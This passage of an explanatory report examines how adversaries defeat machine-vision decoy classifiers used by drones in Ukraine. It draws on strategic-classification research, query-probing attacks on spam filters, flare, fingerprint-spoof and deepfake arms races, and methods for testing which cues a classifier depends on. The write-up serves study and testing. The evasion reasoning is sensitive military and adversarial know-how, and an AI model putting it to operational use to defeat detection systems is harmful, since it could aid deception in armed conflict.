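Here Wᵢ is the cost of changing feature i, Δᵢ is how far that change moves the score, and the gap is the distance from the object's score to the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the "minimum cost camouflage". The adversary uses it only if it costs less than he gains by getting the object past the classifier.

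A decoy with all three cues wrong has a gap of ln 49 + ln 9 + ln 4 = 7.48 to close. Repairing a cue removes its evidence against the decoy and adds the same amount in the decoy's favour, so the score moves by twice the logarithm of that cue's ratio, which is 7.78 for heat, 4.39 for texture and 2.77 for edges. Repairing heat alone closes the gap. Repairing both texture and edges moves the score by only 7.17, which leaves the decoy rejected, so the adversary will either repair heat or make no repairs.

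Requiring 90 percent confidence adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the gap, for a total of 9.67. A decoy that starts with every cue wrong now needs its heat repaired along with either its texture or its edges. The 72 percent rejection rate lasts only until the adversary makes another repair. Once heat and edges both look right on every decoy, the classifier again accepts them all.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the theory on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The researchers then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best response, and it missed 93. For each message, this filter added up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message.

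This near-complete recovery depended on favourable conditions, because the filter knew the spammer's costs and assumed that he was responding to the original filter. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, the original filter missed 408 messages and the improved one missed 164.

In the decoy example, anticipating the heat repair produces much the same rule as retraining. Objects with the right heat and the wrong texture are now mostly decoys, so the classifier rejects them. It rejects 90 percent of repaired decoys and about 10 percent of real vehicles.

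But this classifier has a new weakness. Every decoy now has the right heat, so wrong heat appears only on real vehicles, and the classifier treats it as proof that an object is real. If the adversary stopped repairing heat, the rejection rate would fall to about 2 percent. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar cycle when they ran their game for many rounds. The words that spammers added to look innocent became signs of spam, the spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

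*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies which rule to choose when the other side will see it and respond. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, Contestant, may then alter his input at a cost. Contestant receives 1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if not, so he makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The introductory example is a school that uses the number of books in an applicant's home to predict success. Books are cheap, so parents could fill an attic with unread ones. For a broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury has an optimal rule that accepts everyone above a threshold on a single quantity, which measures how costly a position is to reach.

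For decoys, this means a less accurate cue can be the better choice. Suppose an adversary gains 10 units when a decoy is accepted, and repairing heat costs 1 unit, texture 5 and edges 20. A classifier that follows heat drops from 98 to 49 percent accuracy, and one that follows texture drops from 90 to 45. One that follows edges stays at 80 percent, because repairing edges costs more than the adversary would gain. No fixed rule on these three cues does better, since the adversary can profitably set heat and texture however he likes.

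How hard each feature is to change is usually uncertain. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, using only rough guesses of this difficulty. For example, they treated the number of words as easy to change because a spammer can write longer or shorter messages. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the guesses were moderately wrong and there was only a small amount of manipulation.

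Finding a near-optimal rule has been proved computationally intractable for general cost functions, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies rules that are only locally optimal. This difficulty does not arise with three yes-or-no cues, because a computer can check all 256 possible rules, but it could matter for classifiers that work on whole images.

Neither theory describes war exactly. In Hardt's model, every contestant, qualified or not, wants Jury's acceptance. Jury can therefore raise the bar and expect qualified contestants just below it to change their features enough to clear it. A real tank's crew has no reason to make it look more real, so a higher bar would only make the classifier reject more real tanks. Dalvi's model fits better, since only the adversary's malicious inputs change. But it assumes that the adversary cannot alter innocent inputs,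 whereas an army can disguise its real vehicles as well as improve its decoys. If every decoy had the expected heat signature and no real vehicle did, the heat-only classifier would mislabel every object.

### What the adversary has to know

Both theories assume the adversary knows the classifier. A military would keep its classifier secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can often learn the classifier's rule from its decisions.

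An adversary may also be able to guess the decisive cue. He owns both the real vehicles and the decoys, so he can photograph them, measure which properties differ most, and train his own classifier on the pictures. If training generally favours strong and simple cues, his model may well rely on the same cue as the classifier he wants to fool. This is an inference, and it would fail if that classifier relied on an accident of its own data, such as the soil at one training ground.

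Trial and error can replace some of this knowledge. Lowd and Meek studied an adversary who can only submit inputs and see whether the classifier flags them. If the classifier flags an object only when a particular set of yes-or-no features is present, the adversary can start from a flagged object and change one feature at a time. With n features, this reveals the whole rule in n tests. In the three-cue example, someone who started with a decoy that had every cue wrong would need at most three tests to find that correcting the heat alone gets it accepted.

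Lowd and Meek also tried this on spam filters they had trained on 500,000 emails. The simulated spammer changed words from a 23,000-word dictionary and observed which messages got through. Against a naive Bayes filter, the median attack changed 23 words and took about 261,000 queries. Against a maximum entropy filter, another kind of linear classifier, it changed 10 words and took about 119,000 queries. They attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter's larger number of heavy weights. In the decoy example, too, a heavily weighted cue makes the classifier easy to defeat.

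Nobody could set out 100,000 dummy tanks as tests, and the results would be harder to interpret. An enemy may attack a decoy that his classifier rejected or, if he is short of munitions, ignore one that it accepted. Suppose he attacks 30 percent of the decoys his classifier accepts and 5 percent of those it rejects. With ten decoys of one version, there is an 85 percent chance of two or more attacks if the classifier accepts that version and a 9 percent chance if it rejects it. Testing three versions would take about 30 decoys and give a fairly reliable answer if the enemy did not update the classifier during the test. Lowd and Meek leave open how much an adversary can learn by observation alone, and whether what he learns still works on a classifier that its owners frequently retrain.

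Some research suggests that secrecy can even hurt the classifier's owner. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider loan applicants who cannot see a bank's rule and estimate it from what happened to other people. They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the bank's rule, f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it, and err is the bank's error rate when the applicants respond to the rule named second. The price can be large even when the estimate is nearly right, because applicants move to positions just inside the boundary they believe in, where small errors matter most. Similarly, *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that hiding the current rule can worsen the guaranteed limit on a learner's mistakes when people respond to a weighted average of past rules.

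This argument does not apply to decoys. Ghalme's result depends on qualified applicants who misjudge the rule and lose a loan they would have received under an open one. If only decoys respond, a wrong guess about the rule can only make the classifier reject a decoy it would otherwise have accepted, which helps the classifier's owner. A military therefore benefits from keeping its rule secret, at least until the adversary has seen enough decoys accepted or ignored to correct his guess.

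## How have deceivers repaired cues, and how did detectors respond?

Soldiers in Ukraine have kept changing their decoys and camouflage as drones have gained recognition software, but neither army publishes how its classifiers respond. Photographs and videos show what soldiers built or painted, while claims that these designs fool the software, or no longer do, come from sellers, officials and outside experts. Researchers have measured similar contests more carefully in other fields, especially fake fingerprint and deepfake detection.

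### Decoys advertised with heat and radio signals

The Telegraph's November 2026 investigation of Chinese inflatables is the best public account of decoys sold with a repaired heat cue. According to El Español, some of the dummy aircraft cost a few hundred dollars, and sellers offer to build to order.

Every claim about performance, including the matching heat and radio signals, comes from the sellers. Digi24's *Tancuri și avioane gonflabile, folosite ca momeli în războiul din Ucraina* reports that one Chinese manufacturer, Gauss, claims its dummies have passed tests in combat. *Росія отримала нові приманки для українських дронів*, from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, cautions that nobody has independently confirmed how well all these models work in battle.

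Sales figures are just as uncertain. A woman who often appears in Gauss's advertisements wrote online that she had received an order in March for 500 inflatable tanks, and that the customer then asked for jets, missile trucks and vehicles with radars. She said she did not know what they were for. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* puts Russia's imports from China under the relevant customs code at $121.8 million or more, but the code also covers camping and sports equipment.

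Gauss's catalogue also includes hangars and camouflage shelters that give off heat as if they held equipment. These could avoid several cues at once, because an observer who sees only a warm shelter cannot check the seams, texture or edges of the supposed equipment.

Glavcom lists signs that expose Russian dummies to Ukrainian drone operators, including poor workmanship, a gun barrel that seemed to be losing air in one video, and the absence of track marks on the ground. It adds that Russian soldiers can make false track marks, so they can repair this cue without changing the decoy.

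Ukraine has also received redesigned decoys. Euromaidan Press, summarising a report in The Times, writes that Russian drones and satellites can now distinguish traditional inflatables from real equipment, and that Britain has sent flat-packed decoys resembling air-defence systems and tanks. This is the clearest public case of better detection followed by a new design, but the report concerns surveillance in general and gives no classifier results. The new decoys are lifelike cut-outs, so they may avoid the sagging edges of inflatables but cast the thin shadow of a flat panel.

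### Mannequins beside the road

On 8 November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* reported that Russian forces had begun setting up false positions for mobile fire teams along roads in occupied territory. These teams are small groups, often with a machine gun on a pickup truck, that shoot at drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes photographs of pickups carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets next to mock machine guns. The Ukrainian monitoring channel Exilenova+ also reported mannequins in small shelters and dugouts.

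The claim that these positions are meant to fool drones with machine vision is a guess. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* attributes the claim to Exilenova+, which posted a 12-second video. Focus' *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* attributes it to analysts at Militarnyi and notes that the original source does not directly state their purpose. UNN adds that there is no reliable data on whether the tactic works.

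Russian soldiers had already used mannequins against drones flown by people. In October 2024, UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* reported on videos of uniformed mannequins in a wood, one apparently holding a rocket launcher. Keir Giles of the British think tank Chatham House suggested that the mannequins could make drone operators doubt whether they had the right target. Novyny Donbasu's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті* reported wider use in 2025, again against operators. The 2026 positions could therefore have the same purpose, whether or not the drone carries software.

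Mannequins placed around a decoy remove the cue of empty surroundings, but they do not move, and unheated ones lack body heat. Whether these flaws expose the decoy depends on the sensor and on what the model learned. A model trained on daylight pictures of fire teams might identify one from just a pickup, a gun and some human outlines.

### Striped trucks

Russian crews have also altered real vehicles to make them harder to recognise. If this works, it raises the false rejection rate. Pictures from about the start of June 2026 show supply trucks with black-and-white stripes like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships.

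Todd Humphreys, who works on aerospace and AI at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the stripes on Russian trucks take them outside the training distribution. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, explains that vision models often rely on very specific features and that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in the training data. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because the model's owners would retrain it on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians could then change the pattern and start the cycle again.

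A truck with swirling black-and-white paint has also appeared, and RFE/RL suggested that the patterns might already be evolving. But Euromaidan Press described both stripes and swirls in photographs from the same few days. That leaves little time to collect thousands of pictures and retrain a model in between, so crews may have been trying several patterns at once. A spokesperson for Brave1 said Ukraine was "continuously adapting" but declined to give specifics.

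Other observers doubt that the paint does much. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* quotes Defence Express, a Ukrainian military-technology outlet, as saying the stripes would have little effect on a human drone operator, who might not even notice them through a thermal camera. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* cites experts who point out that the naval original worked against optical rangefinders at long distances, while machine vision works on quite different principles.

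The argument about the operator holds when a person searches the video himself. If he chooses among vehicles that software has flagged, he may never notice a truck the software missed. The thermal argument is stronger, though black paint warms more than white in sunshine, so the stripes might still show faintly. Dazzle paint's history at sea is weak evidence either way, because an unfamiliar pattern can confuse a classifier and a rangefinder for unrelated reasons.

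The closest thing to an official statement about model performance came in 2024, when Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. She gave no error rates. Her claim is also about hiding real aircraft, so it does not show that a decoy would pass as real.

### How long does a new design work?

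Maurin, writing in War on the Rocks, suggests that a new signature may benefit from a "window of first exposure", but that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize a known fake. He expects the window to be short. Humphreys's cycle instead implies that retraining only prompts the next design.

Interviews with Ukrainian developers support the idea of a short window. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study drawing on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they can update them quickly. It also reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but needs a constant supply of new battlefield data as the enemy adapts. The interviewees make, buy or use such software, and the study's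 summary of these findings gives no decoy rejection rates.

*Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence firms will be able to train models on the footage inside a protected Ukrainian system. The frame count does not measure how many distinct decoy designs appear in the footage.

A simple calculation shows what the two views disagree about. Let R be the number of days between a new decoy's first appearance and the arrival of a retrained model on the drones:

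R = n / c + d

Here n is the number of confirmed pictures the model needs, c is the number analysts can confirm per day, and d is the time it takes to train and install the model. Suppose the deceiver replaces all his decoys with a new design every T days, and retraining fully restores the classifier. Each design then works for R of its T days.

With invented values of 2,000 pictures, 100 confirmed per day, and 5 days for training and installation, R is 25 days. If a new design appears every 100 days, the decoys work a quarter of the time. If analysts can confirm only 20 pictures a day, R rises to 105 days and the classifier never catches up. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast one side confirms decoys and how fast the other redesigns them, and neither army publishes those rates.

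Successful designs also tend to stop working sooner, because footage of a drone hitting a dummy may show torn fabric or splintered wood, which gives analysts a confirmed example. Soldiers would reveal less by using a new design sparingly. Retraining may not fully restore the classifier's accuracy, because the remaining cues can be weaker than the one the deceiver repaired.

Maurin treats both claims, that decoys fool classifiers and that classifiers reject them, as hypotheses, because outsiders cannot observe what classifiers decide. Nobody has demonstrated either on the battlefield. Other contests between deceivers and detectors offer better evidence, though they differ from the one over decoys.

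### Heat-seeking missiles and flares

The first heat-seeking missiles, in the 1950s, steered towards the strongest infrared source in view. A burning flare could outshine an aircraft's engine and draw the missile away. Missile designers responded by adding other cues, and open textbooks outline the contest.

Some seekers used colour to tell flares from aircraft. By Wien's law, a hot body radiates most strongly at a wavelength of 2,898 / T micrometres, where T is its temperature in kelvin, so an engine part at 900 kelvin peaks near 3.2 micrometres and a flare at 2,200 kelvin near 1.3. A seeker that compares two wavelength bands can therefore reject the flare even though it is far brighter. Other seekers used motion, because an ordinary flare slows abruptly once it leaves the aircraft.

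Flare makers then brought the flares' spectrum closer to an engine's and gave some flares their own thrust. Many newer seekers form an image, and a single flare lacks an aircraft's outline. Each repair led seeker designers to use a cue that the old seeker had not measured, which often required new hardware.

John Manclark, who had commanded the US squadron that flew Soviet-made fighters, recalled that in a 1987 test the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder missile designed to reject flares, ignored American flares but went for Soviet ones. The Soviet flares burned for different times and at different intensities, and separated from the aircraft differently. Manclark's explanation was that engineers had designed the missile to reject American flares. His account is a recollection without figures, but the failure he describes closely resembles that of a decoy classifier trained only on its owner's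 dummies.

Flares and ground decoys both imitate heat, and a better imitation takes more money and material. Ground decoys and the software that detects them can change much faster than flares and seekers. A new flare needs new chemistry, safety trials and a new stockpile, and a new seeker takes years. Model owners can retrain software in days or weeks, and a workshop can add a heater or a new cover to a decoy almost as fast. Motion also remains a useful cue for telling an aircraft from a flare, because the aircraft must keep flying, but it doesn't help with a parked tank, since a dummy can stay still too.

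### Missile-defence tests with known decoys

An interceptor that meets a ballistic missile above the atmosphere has fewer cues, because without air resistance a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The interceptor's infrared sensor sees distant points of light and has to tell them apart by their brightness, temperature and flicker as they spin.

The dispute over whether this works began with a US flight test in June 1997, in which a sensor flew past a mock warhead and several decoys. Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had worked for the contractor TRW, alleged that the company had overstated how well its software could pick out the warhead, which TRW denied. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, analysed the test and argued that the software could not reliably tell the warhead from the decoys. Scientists who reviewed the software for the Pentagon judged it well designed, but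 cautioned that its performance depended on knowing in advance how the warhead and decoys would look.

In October 1999, in the first attempt to hit a target, the interceptor struck a mock warhead that travelled with one large balloon. Critics objected that the balloon was much brighter than the warhead and that the testers knew this beforehand. Defenders of the programme replied that testing has to start with simple targets, and that intelligence would supply some advance knowledge in a real attack.

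More fundamentally, critics objected that an enemy chooses his decoys after studying the defence. In the 2000 report *Countermeasures*, the Union of Concerned Scientists and researchers at MIT described how an attacker could hide a warhead inside a balloon and release it among empty ones. The defender's knowledge of what a bare warhead looks like would then be useless. A 2022 American Physical Society study found that no missile-defence system had been shown to be effective against realistic intercontinental missile threats.

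The warning about advance knowledge applies directly to decoy classifiers, because a high score on dummies the developer chose is weak evidence of performance on dummies the enemy will choose. But drone units may encounter dummy vehicles every week, while missile-defence engineers get a few expensive flight tests and no combat against intercontinental missiles. A classifier's owner in Ukraine can therefore discover a failure and respond, which a missile-defence operator might have to do within minutes or not at all.

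### Fake fingerprints made of new materials

Error rates have been published for the contest between fingerprint readers and fake fingers. In 2002, Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues in Japan tested 11 commercial systems with fake fingers made of gelatine, and the systems accepted them in about two-thirds or more of attempts. Researchers then built spoof detectors, which classify a print as live skin or a fake. Like decoy classifiers, they rely on small differences in texture and detail between an object and a deliberate copy.

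In *Fingerprint Spoof Detector Generalization* (2021), Tarang Chugh and Anil Jain of Michigan State University tested how well a detector catches fake fingerprints made from a material it wasn't trained on. They used 5,743 images of live fingers and 4,912 of fakes in 12 materials. They held out each material in turn, training the detector on the other 11 and testing it on the one left out. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly rejected 0.2 percent of live fingers.

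On average, the detector caught 75.2 percent of fakes in the unfamiliar material. Chugh and Jain's 2019 paper gives 95.7 percent for the same detector at the same false rejection rate, apparently with familiar materials. Chugh and Jain then used software to blend the textures of known materials, which produced images of fakes that nobody had made. After training on these images, the detector caught 91.8 percent of fakes in unfamiliar materials.

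The new material therefore weakened the detector without disabling it, and the defenders recovered most of the loss without any examples of that material. The same researchers found that six of the 12 materials covered most of the variation, so a few well-chosen types of fake may protect against many others. This is more encouraging than the three-cue example, in which one repair lets every decoy through.

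After this improvement, the organisers of LivDet, a regular competition for spoof detectors, introduced a new method of making fakes in 2021 and reported that it had particularly affected the results. Twenty-three algorithms entered, more than in any earlier edition, so a lack of competitors does not explain the effect.

Detecting battlefield decoys is harder than detecting fake fingers in one way, because analysts must confirm each enemy decoy from a distance, whereas a laboratory can make thousands of fake fingers and know with certainty which images show them. But the classifier's owner has more time to respond to new decoys, because a decoy maker learns only slowly, from whether the enemy attacks. Someone attacking a fingerprint reader can test a new material on his own reader in an afternoon and see at once whether it works.

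### Deepfakes from new generators

Deepfakes are images, video or sound that AI has made or altered convincingly enough to mislead. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes detection as an arms race in which the traces that reveal a fake change as generators improve. Blending and re-encoding hide obvious flaws but can leave subtler ones in the compression pattern or along the edge of the altered region. Repairing a decoy can similarly remove one cue and create another.

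In 2020, Facebook published the results of a competition with more than 2,000 participants. The best average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks fakes above real videos, was 82.56 percent on the public test videos and 65.18 percent on videos the participants had never seen. The unseen videos also included new people and other kinds of alteration and distraction, so the 17-point drop reflects more than a change of generator.

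Utkarsh Ojha, Yuheng Li and Yong Jae Lee (2023) found a reason for such failures in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. Detectors trained on images from one family of generators learned the marks of that family's fakes and classified anything without them as real, including fakes from newer generators. When the researchers instead compared images using the features of a large pretrained model not trained to spot fakes, accuracy on unseen newer generators was 25.9 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method.

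A decoy classifier could fail in the same way if it learned the marks of known dummies and called everything else real. If it instead learned the marks of known real vehicles and rejected everything else, it might catch a new dummy but would also reject a real striped truck. The training data and method would determine which error it made.

The problem was still unsolved in 2025, when Nuria Chandra and colleagues published *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of suspected fakes that had circulated online the previous year. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Leading open-source detectors had an AUC 50 percent lower for video than on earlier benchmarks, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images. A 50 percent drop would reduce even a perfect detector to guessing.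 Models the researchers retrained on part of the collection did better, as did commercial products, but neither matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts.

More varied training data also helps. In *Community Forensics* (2025), Jeongsoo Park and Andrew Owens trained detectors on 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. The detectors performed better on images from unseen generators as the number of generators in the training set rose, even when those generators had similar designs. In 2026, Gazis and colleagues still called detection across generators the field's "central open challenge."

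These results partly support both views about retraining. Retraining on new fakes recovers much of the lost accuracy, consistent with the short-window argument, but new generators have kept causing large losses years after researchers recognised the problem. Deepfakes are probably close to a worst case for detectors, because changing the generator costs almost nothing and forgers can test their fakes against public detectors before releasing them. Decoy makers, by contrast, need fabric, metal or paint for each new design and cannot test it against the enemy's classifier.

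Decoy classifiers also have far less data to learn from. No developer is likely to collect 4,803 decoy designs, and some of the enemy's newest may appear in only a handful of images. Deepfake investigators can also ask where a file came from, and Gazis and colleagues recommend using signed records of a file's origin alongside any detector. An opposing army will not certify which of its tanks are real, so the operator of a decoy classifier has to rely on sensor data.

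## How can testers find the cues a decoy classifier depends on?

Testers can repair one cue on a decoy, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the classifier still rejects it. Repeating this for each cue they can list, and then for pairs of cues, shows which repairs would let decoys through. There is no published example on decoys, so the evidence for each step comes from models that classify animals, cars, X-rays and everyday objects.

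### Listing the candidate cues

A test that changes suspected cues cannot find one that is missing from the testers' list. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that such tests usually need domain experts to choose what to change. For decoys, a first list would include shadow, seams, heat, surface, radar return, movement and surroundings. Testers should add accidents of data collection, such as the camera, the time of day and how software crops each image. Masking the object in each image can show whether the ground alone separates the classes.

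Testers who rely on public photographs can easily overlook cues that appear only in blurred or badly framed pictures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a search for systematic failures in military-vehicle classifiers, found that most images in its public dataset were sharp and had the vehicle in the centre. It therefore also used frames from three videos from Ukraine and footage from military sites in France and Norway.

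Software can also suggest cues. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built around a language model, that proposes a property a classifier may rely on, then generates and edits images to test it. The agent next creates new images with and without that property, and starts again if the classifier's scores do not separate the two sets. It found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. For decoys, the agent's image generator would have to draw convincing dummies and thermal images, which nobody has shown it can do.

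### Changing one cue at a time

The testers first run the unchanged decoys through the classifier and record the decoy rejection rate. They then repair one cue on the same decoys, keep the threshold the same, and record the rate again. The drop in the rate measures how much the classifier depends on that cue. They also record the scores, because a repair can push them close to the threshold without changing any labels.

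Testing the same decoys before and after a change keeps other differences from affecting the result. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a comparison between web photographs of camouflaged military vehicles and 190 images of the same seven types without camouflage. This comparison is weaker because the two sets use different photographs, so distance, light and background may also differ.

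Testers can change a suspected cue physically, in simulation or by editing images. A physical change is the most convincing if testers photograph the decoy before and after from the same position and in the same weather. A simulation lets them change a single property exactly, but the classifier may react to the artificial look of the pictures. Editing real images takes little effort, but an edit can change more than the testers intended. In one example from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a generated edit to a face altered hair colour, gender and makeup together. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether such an edit reveals the classifier's behaviour or the image generator's.

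Two checks reduce these problems. Testers can measure the repaired cue and confirm that it falls within the range of real vehicles, because a classifier that rejects a badly heated dummy may still depend on heat. They can also run a sham edit, which puts the image through the same software without changing the cue. If the rejection rate also falls after the sham edit, the software causes at least part of the effect.

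Careful edits to test images can predict real failures fairly well. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner, then edited test X-rays to look as if another make had taken them. Across 18 classifiers, the change in performance on edited images correlated at 0.93 with the change on real images from the other scanner. The best simple alteration, sharpening the image, reached only 0.30. In a second experiment, on mammograms, the edits predicted the direction of the change in 96 percent of cases but underestimated its size. A test with edited decoys might similarly identify the important cue but underestimate how much the classifier's performance would drop if that cue were removed from the real decoys.

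### The reverse edit

Testers should also put the decoy's version of a cue on a real vehicle, for example by editing a thermal image so that a warm tank looks uniformly cold. If the classifier labels the tank a decoy, the cue can make it reject real vehicles as well as accept decoys. The two effects can differ in size, because a hot engine is stronger evidence of a real tank than a cold engine is of a decoy.

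Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this kind of edit to compute a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the class associated with it, added the cue, and measured the share that the model moved into that class. For decoys, the score would be the share of accepted real vehicles that the classifier rejects once they carry the decoy's cue. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue tested.

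### Changing pairs

Repairing one cue at a time can miss a classifier's dependence on two cues when either can stand in for the other. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports an example from UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which the background and a nearby object both tend to indicate the type of car. An ordinarily trained network was 98.5 percent accurate on pictures like its training set. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 10.1 points lower when only the object was, and 61.4 points lower when both were, more than three times the sum of the separate losses.

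The invented results below show how a test might turn out if testers used 100 decoys and 100 real vehicles and kept the threshold fixed.

| Cue changed | Decoys rejected after repair | Real vehicles rejected after the reverse edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 4 |
| Heat | 81 | 34 |
| Surface texture | 88 | 15 |
| Edges | 94 | 6 |
| Ground | 95 | 4 |
| Heat and texture | 26 | 82 |
| Heat and edges | 67 | 47 |
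| Texture and edges | 80 | 24 |
| All four | 19 | 95 |

*Invented results, not measurements.*

No single repair lowers the rejection rate below 81 percent, so a tester who tried only single repairs would think the classifier fairly robust. Repairing heat and texture together lowers the rate to 26 percent. The reverse edits also implicate heat and texture, and they show that a cold real vehicle is already at considerable risk of rejection.

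The last row helps testers check whether their list of cues is complete. If the classifier used only the four listed cues, and all four were fully repaired, it should reject these decoys about as often as it rejects real vehicles, or 4 percent of the time. It rejects 19 percent of them, so it probably uses at least one cue that the testers did not list or did not fully repair.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of cues, and the seven cues named earlier already give 21. Testers cannot safely skip a pair even if both its cues looked harmless alone.

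### Averages and worst cases

An average score weights each kind of decoy by how often it appears in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of the test decoys have realistic heat, and that the classifier rejects 10 percent of those and 99 percent of the rest. Its average rejection rate is 97.2 percent, even though it accepts nine out of ten decoys with realistic heat. The UrbanCars network had the same problem, with 98.5 percent average accuracy and 20.0 percent in its worst group of pictures.

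*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) likewise describes shortcut reliance that barely affects accuracy and that a standard test can miss. Averaging the results by cue is not enough either, because the four single repairs in the table average 89.5 percent while the worst pair gives 26 percent. An adversary who knew the results would choose that pair. Testers should report every row and state the worst one. The lowest of many rows may be low partly by chance, so they should repeat it with new decoys before relying on its exact value.

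### Attribution maps

Attribution maps, such as the Grad-CAM heat maps of radar images, mark the pixels that most influenced a classifier's decision. Some methods measure how much the classifier's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, work backwards through the network to divide the score among the pixels.

The best-known success of these maps is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading his questioners' faces. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that both scored well on a public set of photographs. For some horse pictures, one classifier's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the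 horse pictures had a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the challenge that used these pictures had overlooked the tags for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the second classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the first's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the second classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". They used the maps to decide where to look and the edits to confirm that the tag mattered.

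Later tests showed why the edits were necessary. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. In one of their checks, described in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a network trained on randomly labelled digits could only guess, yet many of its maps looked much like those from one trained on the correct labels.

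Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, re-examined the watermark result by training networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures. In the first set, 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats carried a watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats did, so the watermark didn't help identify the class. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was uninformative.

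The maps highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. Its presence in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 percent. A map that highlights a seam on a dummy tank may therefore show only that the seam is a sharp line.

Maps can also miss cues. In Lapuschkin's study, people inspecting the maps by hand overlooked a network's use of the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures. The researchers found it only when software sorted the maps into groups. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three cues in their images: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. The maps could locate the tag and stripes if the tester already suspected them, but were unreliable for the blur. In a study with 200 participants, people who did not know about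 the planted cue did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw.

Other user studies also found saliency maps to be of limited help. In a 50-person experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), people using the maps correctly identified which of two concepts mattered more only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, found that maps helped people notice some features a network responds to, but hardly helped them predict its answers on new images.

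A developer can even improve the importance maps without changing the classifier much. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks on pictures with planted shortcuts and penalised maps that placed importance outside the object. On average, this raised the share of importance on the object by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Maps that highlight the object are therefore weak grounds for accepting a decoy classifier.

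However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that explanations contain a significant amount of information about shortcuts, even unknown ones, although people may not be able to see it. Methods that edit or hide content also do better. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) used edits to flag every planted image shortcut it evaluated, with no false alarms on shortcut-free inputs, but each test group had at most 15 inputs. For decoys, maps are best used to add candidate cues to the list, and edits to determine which ones the classifier depends on.

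### How many decoys a test needs

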